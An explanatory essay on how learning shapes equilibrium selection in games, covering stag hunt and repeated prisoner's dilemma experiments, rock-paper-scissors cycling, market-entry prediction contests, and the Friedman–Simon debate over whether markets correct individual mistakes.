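Risk dominance is a better rough guide to whether most people will hunt stag than Dal Bó and colleagues suggest, though they are right that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the first round, most students hunted stag in 11 of the 16 games, but it was risk-dominant in only eight. With experience they moved towards the risk-dominant action, and by the last round most were choosing it in 14 games, with one exact tie and one failure.

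A larger basin meant much more stag hunting in games where stag was risk-dominant, but made little difference in the others. In the earlier experiments, knowing whether stag was risk-dominant didn't improve the researchers' predictions for the eighth round once they had allowed for the size of the basin. Basin size also helps predict cooperation in repeated games.

Neither measure can predict what a particular group will do. In one game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of the students in one session came to hunt stag, while fewer than 20% did in another.

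Caution about money doesn't seem to explain the results. Another 70 students played for points that set their percentage chance of winning $35, so someone who disliked risk had no special reason to avoid stag. By the last round, their choices didn't differ significantly from the first group's in any of the 16 games.

The other games people were playing made a bigger difference. When 134 new students played just one of two games in each round, they hunted stag considerably more often than the students who had faced the same game among 16. This happened even in a game where stag's basin was only 0.38, and in that game the share of students hunting stag rose with experience instead of falling. To test whether 16 games at once were simply harder to think about, the researchers gave another 134 students a single game with five actions. These students behaved much like those with a single two-action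 game, so that kind of complexity isn't the explanation. A hunter's willingness to trust her partner seems to depend partly on the other games she is playing at the time, which aren't reflected in the game's payoffs or basins.

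## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: which of many equilibria learners reach

Two stag hunters who trust each other have no reason to do anything but hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma trust isn't enough, because each player does better by letting the other down. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
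| **Ann defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Ann gains 1 by defecting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If they play only once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get nothing. If they may meet again, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, but so can many other arrangements.

### Why patient players have so many equilibria

Suppose that after each round Ann and Ben play another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. If δ is 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. Ann can now make her cooperation depend on Ben's past cooperation. The strictest way to do this, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until either player defects and then defect for the rest of the match.

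If both follow grim trigger, each earns 1 a round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. A player who defects gets 2 at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, or equivalently if δ is at least 1/2.

Always defecting is still an equilibrium, because someone who cooperates alone loses 1 and doesn't change what the other does. There are many more equilibria in between. For example, Ann might cooperate in every round and let Ben defect in every third, with both defecting for good if either breaks the arrangement. Ann then averages 1/3 a round and Ben 4/3. This is unfair, but Ann prefers 1/3 to the 0 she would get if both always defected. Neither player gains by breaking the arrangement if δ is at least about 0.83.

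In our game, the folk theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can reach almost any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as both are above 0. The economist Jean Tirole called this "an embarrassment of riches", as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) recall in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Equilibrium theory rules out cooperation when δ is below 1/2, but barely narrows down what more patient players will do.

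When the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, economists often assume that players reach the most cooperative one. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, point out that this assumption fits laboratory behaviour very poorly.

### How much trust cooperation needs

Another approach is to ask how confident Ann must be in Ben before she risks cooperating. Suppose she thinks he follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Her expected payoffs are

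grim trigger: p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p),

always defecting: 2p.

These are equal when p is (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.6, Ann should cooperate only if she is at least 2/3 sure of Ben. If δ is 0.75, she needs to be only 1/3 sure. If δ is 0.5, the lowest value at which cooperation is an equilibrium, she has to be certain.

Choosing between these two plans amounts to a stag hunt over a whole match, with grim trigger as stag. Cooperation is risk-dominant when the belief it requires is below 1/2, which in our game happens when δ is above 2/3. The economists Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed this way of applying risk dominance to repeated games.

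Considering only two plans is less restrictive than it seems, because a gentler plan than grim trigger can give the same threshold. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last action. Against someone who always defects, she loses 1 once, just as she would under grim trigger. Two players who use tit-for-tat always cooperate with each other.

If defecting on a cooperator gains g and cooperating with a defector loses l, the belief that cooperation requires is

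(1 − δ)l / (δ − (1 − δ)(g − l)).

The loss l doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium, because in equilibrium each player is sure of the other's plan. But when l is larger, a player who isn't sure needs more confidence that the other will cooperate. If l rises from 1 to 3 in our game with δ at 0.75, the required belief rises from 33% to 60%, although cooperation is still an equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/2.

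### What people learn over many matches

Early experiments found only a modest effect of δ. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play one match against a computer that followed a fixed strategy. Increasing δ from 0.105 to 0.895 raised first-round cooperation from 19% to 36%. In their next experiment, cooperation was lower at the highest δ than at the middle one.

Later experimenters let people play many matches, usually with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers and used it to estimate what would happen with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, for which g and l are both 0.5.

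| Continuation probability | Belief required | 1978 experiment | Estimate for first match | Estimate for fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | Not an equilibrium | 19% | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 36% | 62% | 81% |

People seem to start out only slightly sensitive to the chance of meeting again, and experience makes them much more sensitive to it. The estimates for the fifteenth match are less certain because fewer than half of the people played fifteen matches. But the same pattern had largely emerged by the seventh match, which every experiment reached.

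In an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. But being a possible equilibrium isn't enough to make cooperation common. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder later assembled 161 sessions, including most of the same data. People cooperated in 10.5% of their choices when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, 18.6% when it could be but wasn't risk-dominant, and 53.6% when it was risk-dominant.

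Cooperation also depends on the size of the required belief. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, estimated this effect from the pooled data on experienced players. By their estimate, about 85% of people cooperate in the first round when the required belief is 4%, about 50% when it is 33%, and about 24% when it is 69%. When the required belief is above 50%, cooperation is low and changes little.

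The threshold therefore predicts average cooperation well, but it can't fully explain how people decide. If half of the other players cooperate and Ann needs only a one-in-three chance that her partner will, she should cooperate, and so should everyone else with correct beliefs. Yet about half of experienced players in this situation defect.

### More people to trust

Boczoń and colleagues tested whether the threshold works because it measures doubt about other people. They had 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh play 20 matches each with δ at 0.75. The two-player version was our game, with $11 for mutual defection and $20 for mutual cooperation. In larger groups, a player got the benefit of cooperation only if all the others cooperated.

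With three partners instead of one, Ann still needs to be at least 1/3 sure that all of them will cooperate. If she thinks they decide independently, she must be about 69% sure of each, since 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 1/3. The researchers could offset this by lowering both the gain from defecting and the loss from cooperating alone from $9 to $1. Ann would then again need to be only 33% sure of each of her three partners, and she would need to be 69% sure of each if she had nine.

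An earlier version of the paper, by Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), gives the cooperation rates for the last five matches:

| Players | Gain from defecting | Belief required about each partner | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 18% |

In later rounds, the first two games had similar cooperation rates despite their different sizes and payoffs, as the threshold predicts. The threshold predicts first-round cooperation much less well. Cooperation in that round was about 30 percentage points higher in each $1 game than in the $9 game with the same threshold. A plausible reason is that trying to cooperate and failing costs only $1 in the $1 games, so more people think it worth a try. Many of these attempts were hopeless, since in the groups of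 ten no player in these matches ever saw all nine others cooperate.

To test whether doubt about others was the cause, the researchers let groups of four chat before each match in the $9 game. Nearly everyone cooperated in the first round, and about 80% did in later rounds. Chat helped much less when δ was 0.5, where cooperation is only just an equilibrium. Cooperation started at 30% and fell to 4% in later rounds. So the threshold is useful only when people can't talk. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, has proposed a different critical value of δ for players who can communicate. It correctly predicted cooperation in experiments where the usual critical values did not.

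Even without chat, habits from one game didn't last long in another. Some students switched from groups of four to pairs after ten matches, and their first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18% to 60%. Others switched from pairs to groups of four. Their first-round cooperation began at 60% but fell to 17% by their tenth match in the larger groups.

Making success easier can also reduce cooperation. In one version, only two members of a group of four had to cooperate for everyone to benefit. People in these groups cooperated less than people in ordinary pairs, probably because they also had to work out which two would do it.

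### Learning how to begin

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder explain these patterns with a form of reinforcement learning. In the data, what people did after the first round depended mostly on what had just happened. They nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation and rarely after mutual defection. After a round in which only one player had cooperated, each cooperated about a third of the time. The model keeps these habits fixed and assumes that people learn only how to begin a match:

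chance of cooperating in round 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βΔ + E))).

Δ is how far δ exceeds the level at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant, so in our game it is δ − 2/3. E stands for experience and starts at zero. After each match in which a player earned a total of V,

new E = old E + λV if she began by cooperating,

new E = old E − λV if she began by defecting.

The estimates are −0.268 for α, 1.291 for β and 0.182 for λ. In our game, beginners therefore hardly respond to δ, cooperating 41% of the time if it is 0.6 and 46% if it is 0.75.

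Suppose δ is 0.75 and Ann's first match lasts four rounds. If she and Ben cooperate throughout, she earns 4, and her chance of cooperating at the start of the next match rises to 64%. If she defects in the first round and both defect from then on, she earns 2, and her chance falls to 37%. She would have earned 4 by cooperating, but she learns only from the payoff she received. This helps explain why many people keep defecting when cooperation would earn them more.

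It also explains why the threshold predicts so well even though people probably don't calculate it. When cooperation wasn't risk-dominant, people who began by defecting earned more than those who began by cooperating in nearly every session. When it was only just risk-dominant, the two groups earned about the same, and first-round cooperation stayed near 50%. Longer matches reward cooperators more, which fits the finding that people cooperate more after matches that lasted longer than expected.

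To test the model, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted average cooperation in each session from data on other sessions. They simulated people playing matches of the same lengths, without using anything the session's real players had done. They compared the model's predictions with those of three machine-learning methods, which look for patterns in the data without a theory of behaviour. The table shows their results, converted into a typical error in percentage points, with the best machine-learning method for each task.

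| Prediction | New sessions | New kinds of game | Second half of a session from first halves of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Straight line based on Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

The learning model predicts new sessions of familiar games slightly better than the best machine-learning method, but the difference is not significant. It has a clearer advantage in predicting longer play and probably has one in predicting new kinds of game. Machine learning might catch up with more data, since it usually benefits from data sets much larger than 161 sessions. Making the learning model more realistic hardly helped. Adding a second type of person improved it only slightly, and letting people learn in later rounds made no noticeable difference.

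The researchers also used the model to simulate far more matches than anyone could play in a laboratory. The next table shows cooperation after 10,000 simulated matches in groups of 14 people, who changed partners between matches. The games come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiment, and the required beliefs follow from the games' payoffs.

| Continuation probability | Belief required | Median cooperation | Middle 90% of groups |
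|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% | 54–100% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 51% | 18–83% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 40% | 0–79% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1% | 0–5% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 6% | 0–38% |
| 0.5 | Not an equilibrium | 1% | 0–4% |

In the third game, identical learners can end up never cooperating or cooperating most of the time, depending on whom they met early on and how long their matches lasted. An experimenter who ran only one or two sessions of such a game could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Chance matters less in larger groups, but even with 100 people, cooperation still ranges from 15% to 64%.

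*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) simulated players that used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate value for each action in each situation. The simulated players learned to cooperate under roughly the same conditions as people did, although the experiments with people covered only a limited range of payoffs.

### A rule that favours collusion

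Some learning rules favour cooperation much more strongly than people do. In the theoretical paper *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) apply to repeated games the kind of hypothesis testing that favoured stag in the stag hunt. Each player now holds a belief about how the others respond to recent events. As before, she may replace a belief even if it passes its test, but the more she expects to earn, the less likely she is to do so.

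For example, suppose Ann and Ben each replace a belief that has passed with probability 0.1^(2 + average payoff). Each replaces such a belief one time in 100 under mutual defection and one time in 1,000 under mutual cooperation. In the unfair arrangement where Ben defects every third round, Ann replaces a passing belief about one time in 215, ten times as often as Ben, so she is more likely to upset the arrangement. Wang and Wu prove that in repeated games too, when such replacements are rare, the rule favours approximate equilibria where the least satisfied player is as well off as possible, which in our game means mutual cooperation.

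The rule doesn't depend on how much trust cooperation needs. It should favour cooperation even when δ is 0.6, where Ann has to be 2/3 sure that Ben will cooperate and most people in experiments would defect. This is a reason not to use the theorem to predict what people will do, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about the very long run.

Wang and Wu also show that longer memories never make the least satisfied player worse off, apart from small errors in beliefs. Players who remember three rounds can ignore the oldest and do everything that players who remember two can, so they have at least as many equilibria to choose from. But longer memories need not help. In our game, remembering one round is enough if players see each other's actions clearly, since they can cooperate as long as both did so last time.

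The paper's main application is to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is $12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns $16. If each produced 3, they would split the monopoly profit, earning $18 each. A firm that cheats by producing 4 earns $20 once. If both firms then produce 4 for two rounds, the cheating firm earns $2 less in each round than if both had kept producing 3, so a patient firm won't cheat.

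The firms don't need to agree on any of this or aim for the highest joint profit. Wang and Wu prove that if the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and can observe output accurately enough, the learning rule can be set so that every long-run outcome gives all of them more than the lowest competitive profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as we like to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which in the example is the monopoly profit.

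Earlier simulations had found that pricing algorithms based on Q-learning can sustain collusion. Wang and Wu offer a reason why learning might select collusive outcomes over competitive ones. Their claim that collusion is "inevitable" applies only to their own learning rule with suitable settings, and it requires firms to know how profits depend on output and to coordinate when they test their beliefs and restart play. Long memories also soon become impractical. Even in our two-action game, a player who remembers ten rounds needs a belief about how her partner would respond to each of more than a million histories.

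## Rock-paper-scissors: when learning keeps cycling

In the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learners can settle on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium. If the winner of each round takes $1 from the loser and a tie pays nothing, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time.

This equilibrium is hard to learn because, as in matching pennies, nobody gains by keeping to it. Small errors can also lead to large corrections. If Ben plays rock 34% of the time and the other two actions 33% each, Ann's best response is to play paper every time.

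### Eight rounds by hand

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, players make such corrections by best-responding to each other's past choices. Suppose Ann begins with rock and Ben with paper, and a player who finds two actions equally good repeats the one they played last. The records below list the counts of rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Round | Ben's record | Ann plays | Ann's record | Ben plays |
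|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Rock | – | Paper |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | 1, 0, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | 0, 2, 0 | Scissors | 1, 0, 1 | Rock |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 1, 0, 2 | Rock |
| 5 | 2, 2, 0 | Paper | 1, 0, 3 | Rock |
| 6 | 3, 2, 0 | Paper | 1, 1, 3 | Rock |
| 7 | 4, 2, 0 | Paper | 1, 2, 3 | Rock |
| 8 | 5, 2, 0 | Paper | 1, 3, 3 | Scissors |

Before round 5, for example, Ben has played rock twice and paper twice. Against that record, rock would have lost $2, scissors would have broken even and paper would have won $2, so Ann plays paper.

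Both players then repeat each action for longer and longer. From round 2, Ann's runs last 3, 7, 11 and 15 rounds, and each later run is four rounds longer than the one before. After 100 rounds she has played rock 35 times, paper 26 times and scissors 39 times. After 10,000 rounds a run lasts about 280 rounds, which is less than 3% of the total, so no single run changes the overall frequencies much, and they approach one-third each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium under fictitious play in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

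As in matching pennies, the choices that produce these frequencies are predictable. Anyone who noticed that Ann had just played scissors ten times in a row could win money from her by playing rock.

### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that in some games even the frequencies never settle. In one version, the winner gets $2, the loser gets $1 and a tie pays nothing. The equilibrium is still one-third each. If Ann starts with rock and Ben with scissors, fictitious play now goes like this:

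| Rounds | Ann plays | Length of run | Share of all her choices by the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Rock | 4 | 100% |
| 5–37 | Scissors | 33 | 89% |
| 38–262 | Paper | 225 | 86% |
| 263–1,732 | Rock | 1,470 | 85% |

Each run is more than six times as long as the one before, so the latest run always outweighs everything that came earlier.

The difference comes from how fast an action's lead grows and shrinks. In the ordinary game, rock's lead over scissors in Ann's calculations grows by $1 each time rock beats scissors and shrinks by $2 each time it loses to paper. In Shapley's version, the lead grows by $2 after a win and shrinks by only $1 after a loss, so Ann takes much longer to give rock up.

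Ann and Ben benefit from failing to reach equilibrium. In this sequence they never tie, so they earn a combined $3 in every round. In equilibrium they would tie a third of the time and earn a combined average of $2 per round.

### Equilibrium against learning rules

*Predicting How People Play Games* (Erev and Roth, 1998) tests whether learning rules describe people better than equilibrium does. Erev and Roth gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added a new one. They simulated each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a reinforcement learning rule with one parameter predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did.

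Those experiments weren't a random sample of games, and equilibrium predicted play much less accurately in some experimenters' games than in others'. For *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) therefore generated 40 two-action games at random, each with a single, mixed equilibrium. Each pair of players played one game for 500 rounds. The players knew the odds and earned four cents for each win.

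In one game, the first player wins 63% of the time if both choose A and 17% if both choose B. She wins 8% of the time if only she chooses A, and 1% if only her opponent does. In equilibrium she chooses A about 23% of the time. The nine people who played her part chose A 54% of the time, even in the last 100 rounds.

Erev and colleagues scored each theory by the number of pairs a researcher would have to watch before those pairs' average behaviour predicted a new pair as well as the theory did. For the first 100 rounds, equilibrium scored less than one pair and simple reinforcement learning scored just over 37. For the last 100 rounds, equilibrium scored between one and two pairs, while every other model they tested scored more than ten. Experience therefore brought people closer to equilibrium, but equilibrium still predicted their behaviour poorly after 400 rounds of practice.

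### A competition to predict market entry

Another way to compare theories is to have researchers predict experiments whose results they haven't seen. Erev, Ert and Roth (2010), in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*, organised a contest of this kind. In each round, four players separately decided whether to enter a market. Entering paid

10 − k × (number of entrants) + the result of a gamble,

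where the gamble averaged about zero. Staying out also paid about zero on average, with less risk. If k is 4, two entrants earn 2 each on average, but a third would bring everyone down to −2, so in equilibrium half the players enter.

In the first experiment, 120 students played 40 randomly generated games in groups of four, with 50 rounds of each game. Nobody told them the payoff rule, but after each round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid.

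Equilibrium predicted quite well which games would attract more entrants, with correlations of just over 0.8 in the second half. The predictions were worse when the gamble was large. In one game with k at 4, the gamble paid 20 with an 80% chance and −80 otherwise, and about 63% of the players entered. In another, it paid 60 with a 6% chance and −4 otherwise, and about 41% entered. The equilibrium entry rate is 50% in both games.

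People who judge a gamble from a few past rounds would make both mistakes. Three random rounds of the first gamble contain no loss about half the time, and three rounds of the second contain no win 83% of the time. The organisers' best model, I-SAW, works this way. In the model, each player sometimes enters or stays out at random and sometimes repeats the last choice, especially when recent results weren't surprising. Otherwise, the player compares the two options by combining up to three remembered rounds with the average of all past rounds.

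The table gives the errors from Erev, Ert and Roth's July 2010 correction. The scores combine entry rates, earnings and how often players switched, and a perfect model would score about 1.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium, nobody randomises | 33.4 |
| Equilibrium, everyone randomises alike | 24.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.7 |
| Fictitious play with logit choice | 7.7 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 6.6 |
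| I-SAW | 1.4 |

These figures slightly favour the learning models, which the organisers fitted to these same games, whereas equilibrium has no parameters to adjust. The contest itself used 40 new games. Twenty-two teams entered, according to *Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010). The winning entry, described in *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2011), changed I-SAW so that players draw their small sample from only the last six rounds. Its prediction error was 1.02, compared with 1.17 for the original I-SAW.

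The six-round limit may not matter much. When the winners fitted both models to the second set of games and predicted the first, the errors were almost the same, at 1.61 and 1.62. The organisers' broader conclusion, that small samples predict much better than running averages, is based on a much larger difference in error. But people in these games had to learn the payoffs from experience, so the advantage might be smaller when they know the rules. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) also cites Timothy Salmon's finding that experimental data usually do little to distinguish between learning models.

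### Looking for cycles in the laboratory

These comparisons mostly concern how often people choose each action, so they can't show whether play cycles. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) tested this using versions of the game with the same equilibrium but different predictions about learning. In that equilibrium, rock and paper each have probability 1/4, scissors has probability 1/2, and the average payoff is 48.

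In the stable version, a tie pays 36, winning pays 30 or 60 more than a tie, and losing pays 6 or 12 less. In the unstable version, a tie pays 60, winning pays only 6 or 12 more, and losing pays 30 or 60 less. Everyone plays against the average of the same group, so a tie means doing what others do. When ties pay well, people have reason to choose the same action, and the group moves away from equilibrium. In Shapley's game, by contrast, Ann and Ben adjust separately, and poorly paid ties keep them from reaching equilibrium.

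Cason and colleagues ran 11 sessions, each with eight students. In the treatment best suited to cycles, the students could change their mix of rock, paper and scissors at any time during a three-minute period, but each change took effect gradually. A coloured map showed them what every possible mix would currently earn.

Typical groups cycled about ten times in three minutes, in the direction that best responses would take them. When the researchers changed the payoffs to reverse the predicted direction, the students cycled the other way. Cycles were larger in the unstable version, as the theory predicts, though smaller than exact best responses would produce. But groups also cycled in the stable version. The swings usually shrank with practice but didn't die out, and groups remained a straight-line distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium proportions. They may have failed to settle because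 people changed their choices in steps that were too large.

Equilibrium still predicted the average proportions fairly well:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Average over the predicted unstable cycle | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Stable version, gradual changes | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Unstable version, gradual changes | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
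| Unstable version, separate rounds without mixing | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% | 50.7 |

Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium proportions in every treatment, but those proportions were never off by more than about nine percentage points. In the unstable version, the average over the predicted cycle matched play better than equilibrium did, and students earned more than the equilibrium payoff. Equilibrium can therefore be used to estimate roughly how often people play scissors, but predicting what they will play next requires a theory of learning.

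Cycles are harder to find when everyone chooses at once in separate rounds. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, used that format for a game with a fourth, inferior action and reported no cycles. In the later experiment, the stable version showed no clear cycles in separate rounds either. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this and reports significant cycles in all these treatments after correcting two mistakes in the method for counting cycles.

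Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also found cycles when members of a group played in separate rounds and random pairs. They explained the cycles by how players react to their last result. Players who had just won were more likely to repeat their action than to switch to either of the others.

Such reactions can make a group cycle even if nobody favours a direction. Suppose 60% of a large group plays rock and 20% plays each of the others. Winners repeat their action 60% of the time, and everyone else repeats a third of the time. Those who switch are equally likely to choose either alternative. In the next round, 34% play rock, 34% play paper and 31% play scissors. Paper gains more than scissors because most paper players have just beaten rock and many of them repeat. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) reports computer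 simulations that confirm this effect, but adds that the rule only describes behaviour and might result from a deeper learning process.

### When games get complicated

To check whether rock-paper-scissors is a special case, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players learning games with many possible actions. For a wide range of settings, play never settled down. It was often chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the players' later choices are practically unpredictable. An observer might think the players were randomising, but they wouldn't be playing an equilibrium.

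A follow-up with more players, *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), used a special case of experience-weighted attraction and randomly generated payoffs. Complex behaviour was more likely when players responded sharply to payoffs and forgot slowly, and when there were more of them. It meant cycles or chaos when the players' interests conflicted. When their interests agreed, play could instead settle on many different outcomes, as in the coordination games.

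Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked in the payoff table for the reason learning can fail to settle. Suppose two players take turns switching to a best response. They either reach a cell that neither wants to leave or end up in a loop, as they always do in rock-paper-scissors. Pangallo and colleagues found that a variety of learning rules tend not to reach equilibrium in games with such loops, and that the loops are especially common in complicated, competitive games.

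A simple calculation shows why both features matter. If a game has no equilibrium without randomising, players who keep choosing best responses can only cycle. With two actions each and random payoffs, one game in eight has no such equilibrium if the players' payoffs are unrelated, and one in three if one player's gain is the other's loss. With ten actions each, the proportion rises to about a third for unrelated payoffs and to all but about one in 9,000 for opposed ones.

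These results come from randomly generated games and simulated players. Real games may have more structure, and Robinson's theorem still guarantees that the frequencies settle under fictitious play when interests are exactly opposed. But the results suggest that researchers shouldn't assume equilibrium in a complicated, competitive game without evidence that people can reach it.

### Which mixed equilibria can people learn?

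Some mixed equilibria are learnable in a stronger sense, in which the players' current strategies settle and not just their long-run averages. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, identify a condition that such equilibria have to meet. Each player in their model moves a small step towards a noisy best response:

new mix = (1 − η) × old mix + η × noisy best response,

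where η is the size of the step. The noise can follow logit choice or many other rules.

So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if small disturbances neither grow nor shrink at first, whatever payoff-improving rule each player follows. The players then circle the equilibrium without being driven away from it, and a little noise in their choices draws them inward. So and Ma prove that if every point near a mixed equilibrium has this property, players who start close enough will settle as near to it as we like, provided their choices are precise enough and their steps small enough. If the equilibrium itself lacks the property, players using some versions of the rule will never settle near it, however small their steps.

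In ordinary rock-paper-scissors with logit choice and λ = 10, players who start near equilibrium settle there if each step covers less than about 6% of the distance to their logit response. With λ = 30, the limit is about 0.7%, so more precise players have to adjust more slowly. In Shapley's game, no step is small enough once λ is above 2.

So and Ma also prove that an equilibrium surrounded by uniformly stable points must be collectively rational, meaning that no nearby joint change of strategy would benefit every player. They count a change as benefiting Ann only if her new strategy earns more against Ben's new strategy than her equilibrium mix would. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mix earns zero on average against any strategy. Ann and Ben can't both earn more than zero, because one's gain is the other's loss.

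Shapley's game fails this test. A player using the equilibrium mix averages $1 whatever the other player does, but if Ann always plays rock and Ben splits evenly between paper and scissors, both average $1.50. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt fails too, since two hunters who always hunt stag both do better. This fits the earlier example, in which learning led hunters away from that equilibrium to one of the two conventions. The result applies only to mixed equilibria, so it doesn't rule out learners settling on mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

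"Collectively rational" is also too strong a name for the condition. Suppose that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors each player also receives $3 whenever the other plays rock. Both would earn $3 a round by always playing rock, compared with an average of $1 in equilibrium. But neither player's choice affects their own bonus, so the bonus doesn't change how they learn, and the equilibrium still meets the condition.

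The condition is also strict. With two players, it holds only if removing such bonuses and rescaling one player's payoffs turns the game into one where the players' interests are exactly opposed. Every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed meets the condition, including matching pennies with prizes. But in a randomly generated game, a mixed equilibrium in which each player uses three or more actions would almost never meet it, which is consistent with how often Galla and Farmer's simulated players failed to settle.

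## Forecasting a market price: do markets correct individual mistakes?

In the games described so far, players stayed in however many mistakes they made. In a market, however, a firm that keeps losing money eventually closes, and one person's high guess may offset another's low one. Many economists accept that people are boundedly rational but, for these reasons, still expect markets to behave as if everyone optimised.

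### As if by calculation

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. His best-known illustration is an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the physics. Nobody thinks he does the calculations, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots were very different from the ones they would give. Friedman argued that firms that survive competition likewise act as if they had calculated their best choices.

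Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made a weaker claim. A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, as long as it makes some profit, so it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of them planned a route. But the survivors may not have chosen the best road, because if two roads had petrol and one was twice as long, drivers on both would keep going.

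Long survival doesn't prove skill either. In an example Alchian borrows from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Selection is more likely to work among investors, whose wealth depends directly on their beliefs. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and bet all of it every day on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows the odds, while the other thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Each divides their money between heads and tails according to their beliefs, and they split the pot in proportion to their winning bets. After one head, the first investor's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 54.5%. This is the same calculation as Bayesian updating, with wealth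 in place of confidence. After 100 days with 60 heads, the first investor has 88% of the wealth.

Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that most economic models assume investors have correct beliefs. Their research and Alvaro Sandroni's support this assumption for the long run if investors are equally patient and can bet on every possible event. If some bets aren't available, people with worse beliefs may survive in the market.

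### Simon's reply

Simon argued in his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that much of the evidence for optimisation would look the same if nobody optimised. For example, people buy less of something when its price rises, but Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that they would tend to do this under many other decision rules. Suppose shoppers with $12 each divide it at random between apples and bread. On average they spend $6 on apples, which buys six at $1 each but only three at $2.

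Where the theories make different predictions, Simon thought the evidence went against optimisation. In experiments on probability, and in Howard Kunreuther's study of who buys flood insurance, people didn't even behave as if they had done the calculations.

Friedman compared economic theory to the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance but works well for a ball dropped from a roof. Simon replied that nobody can use this law to predict how a heavy body sinks in molasses. Both men thought that economists must specify where a formula works, but they disagreed about how often simplified theories work in the economy.

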